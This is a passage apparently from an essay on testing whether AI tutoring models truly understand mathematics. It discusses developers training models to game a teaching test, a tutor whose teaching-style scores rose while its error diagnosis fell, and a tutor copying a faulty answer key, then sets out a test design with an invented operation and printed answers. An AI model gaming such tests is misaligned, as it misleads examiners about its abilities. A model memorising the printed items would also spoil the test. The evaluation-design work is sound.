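Developers can also train a model for the teaching test itself, for example by generating thousands of conversations about mistakes with fractions and rewarding the model for good replies. In the worked example with Bayes' rule, a model without understanding had a 0.20 chance of handling the pupil's 2¾. If this training raises that chance to 0.70, the likelihood ratio falls from 0.80/0.20 = 4 to 0.80/0.70, or about 1.14. A good reply then raises the examiner's confidence that the model understands from 65% to 68%, instead of to 88%.

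The tutors that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained show something like this. The one with the penalty of 1.25 learned to write more like a good tutor but got no better at finding students' mistakes. On *MathTutorBench*, which played no part in its training, its score for the quality of its teaching messages rose from 0.37 to 0.57, while its score for finding a student's first mistake fell from 0.39 to 0.35 and its score for solving problems fell from 0.87 to 0.83.

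The obvious defence is to test a model on material it hasn't been trained on. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on eight of their nine altered rules and tested it on the ninth. Its accuracy on the new rule mostly fell or barely changed, except when the rule was just to put a minus sign in front of the result. This is encouraging for examiners, but it comes from one small model and one training method. Do and colleagues found that when they trained simulated students on one collection of misconceptions, much of the improvement carried over to another. A developer who trained a model on enough made-up rules might well get it to handle new ones. It would then be hard to call this gaming, because the ability to handle new rules is a large part of what the examiner is testing for.

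### A test with an invented operation

The following design combines these defences. Define a new operation by

a◊b = ab − a.

Then 3◊4 = 12 − 3 = 9, but 4◊3 = 12 − 4 = 8. No textbook explains ◊, but there is still something to understand about it. a◊b means b lots of a with one lot taken away, or a × (b − 1). If a shop gives one item free, a◊b is the price of b items at a pounds each. Four items at £3 cost £9, and three items at £4 cost £8, so the order matters.

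The teacher model gets only the definition, without the test problems, the list of planted errors or an answer key. Results from Shen and colleagues support withholding the key. Their small tutor got 78.2% of its problems right without a key, but only 61.3% with a key in which every answer was one too high. Of its 387 wrong answers with that key, 272 were the false number from the key. A teacher with a correct key may be following it in the same way without anyone noticing.

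Each student starts with the same wrong answer, 4◊3 = 9. One has seen that 3◊4 = 9 and assumes that order doesn't matter. Others get to 9 differently.

| What the student does | 4◊3 | 3◊4 | 2◊5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Assumes order doesn't matter, and puts the smaller number first | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Always takes away 3 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Takes away the second number | 9 | 8 | 5 |

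A teacher that replies with the definition treats all three mistaken students alike. Asking for 3◊4 separates only the third mistake from the other two, while asking for 2◊5 separates all three. The test should also include a few students who correctly answer 8, some by following the rule and some by always subtracting 4, to catch teachers that approve every right answer or find fault with every student.

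The students come from several model families, none of them the teacher's. Each knows only its own wrong version of ◊, so it can't recall the right one. Before the test, the examiner checks that each student keeps its error when merely told to try again. The students also mustn't announce what they have assumed, because a student that volunteers "I thought the order didn't matter" has done the diagnosis for the teacher. Adak and colleagues list such "profile leakage" among the hazards of simulated students.

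**The withheld problems.** After the lesson, the students answer questions that the teacher has never seen:

- What is 1¾◊3? (It is 3½, because taking one lot of 1¾ from three leaves two.)
- If x◊4 = 21, what is x? (7)
- When does a◊b equal b◊a? (Only when a and b are the same.)
- Five notebooks cost £6 each and one is free. Write the price with ◊. (6◊5, which is £24.)
- What happens to a◊b if b goes up by 1? (It goes up by a.)

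The teacher answers the same questions in a separate conversation, where it is given only the definition. If the students can answer them and the teacher can't, the students worked out the answers themselves.

In a control lesson, a second group of students with the same errors gets only the definition of ◊. This control matters because many models can apply a rule once they have it. With a stated rule and no examples, Qwen2.5 72B got 81.7% in *MatheMagic*. Suppose the taught students go from 2 right answers in 10 to 9, and the students with only the definition go from 2 to 8. The lesson then added only 1 right answer to what the definition alone achieved. A third group could get its replies from a program that prints the nearest match in a library of tutoring transcripts, which would show how much students improve with stored replies alone.

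**Scoring.** The examiner reports the diagnosis and the added gain separately, since a teacher may manage one without the other. To measure diagnosis, the examiner asks the teacher to predict each mistaken student's answer to 2◊6 before correcting anything. The three errors lead to different answers (10, 9 and 6), so a program can mark the predictions. A teacher guessing among the three would be right a third of the time. With 12 mistaken students whose errors the examiner drew at random, it would get 9 or more right only about 0.4% of the time.

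Judges decide only whether the lesson gave a true reason why the order matters. The examiner sets the pass mark beforehand. The examiner also invents a new operation for the next round, because transcripts of this round may end up in training data.

### What a pass would leave open

A model can learn a new rule from its prompt alone. It can calculate with ◊ by reading the definition, then try possible mistakes until one gives 9. This takes more than matching answers, but it may show only that the model can work well with a rule in its prompt. In a new conversation without the definition, the model would have no information about ◊.

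The operation isn't completely new either. It combines multiplication and subtraction, and mathematics competitions have long used made-up operations, often with a question about whether the order matters. A model may have learned to try both orders with any unfamiliar symbol. A stranger operation would make this less likely, but people would also find it harder, and the examiner would have trouble writing stories and planting plausible mistakes.

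Passing also would not settle whether the model understands why 1¾ ÷ ½ is 3½. It might reason carefully about ◊, where it has no lesson to copy, and still give a pupil with a fraction problem the stock explanation. The examiner has to test division itself, using rare mistakes and awkward remainders, and accept that some of the replies may be in the training text.
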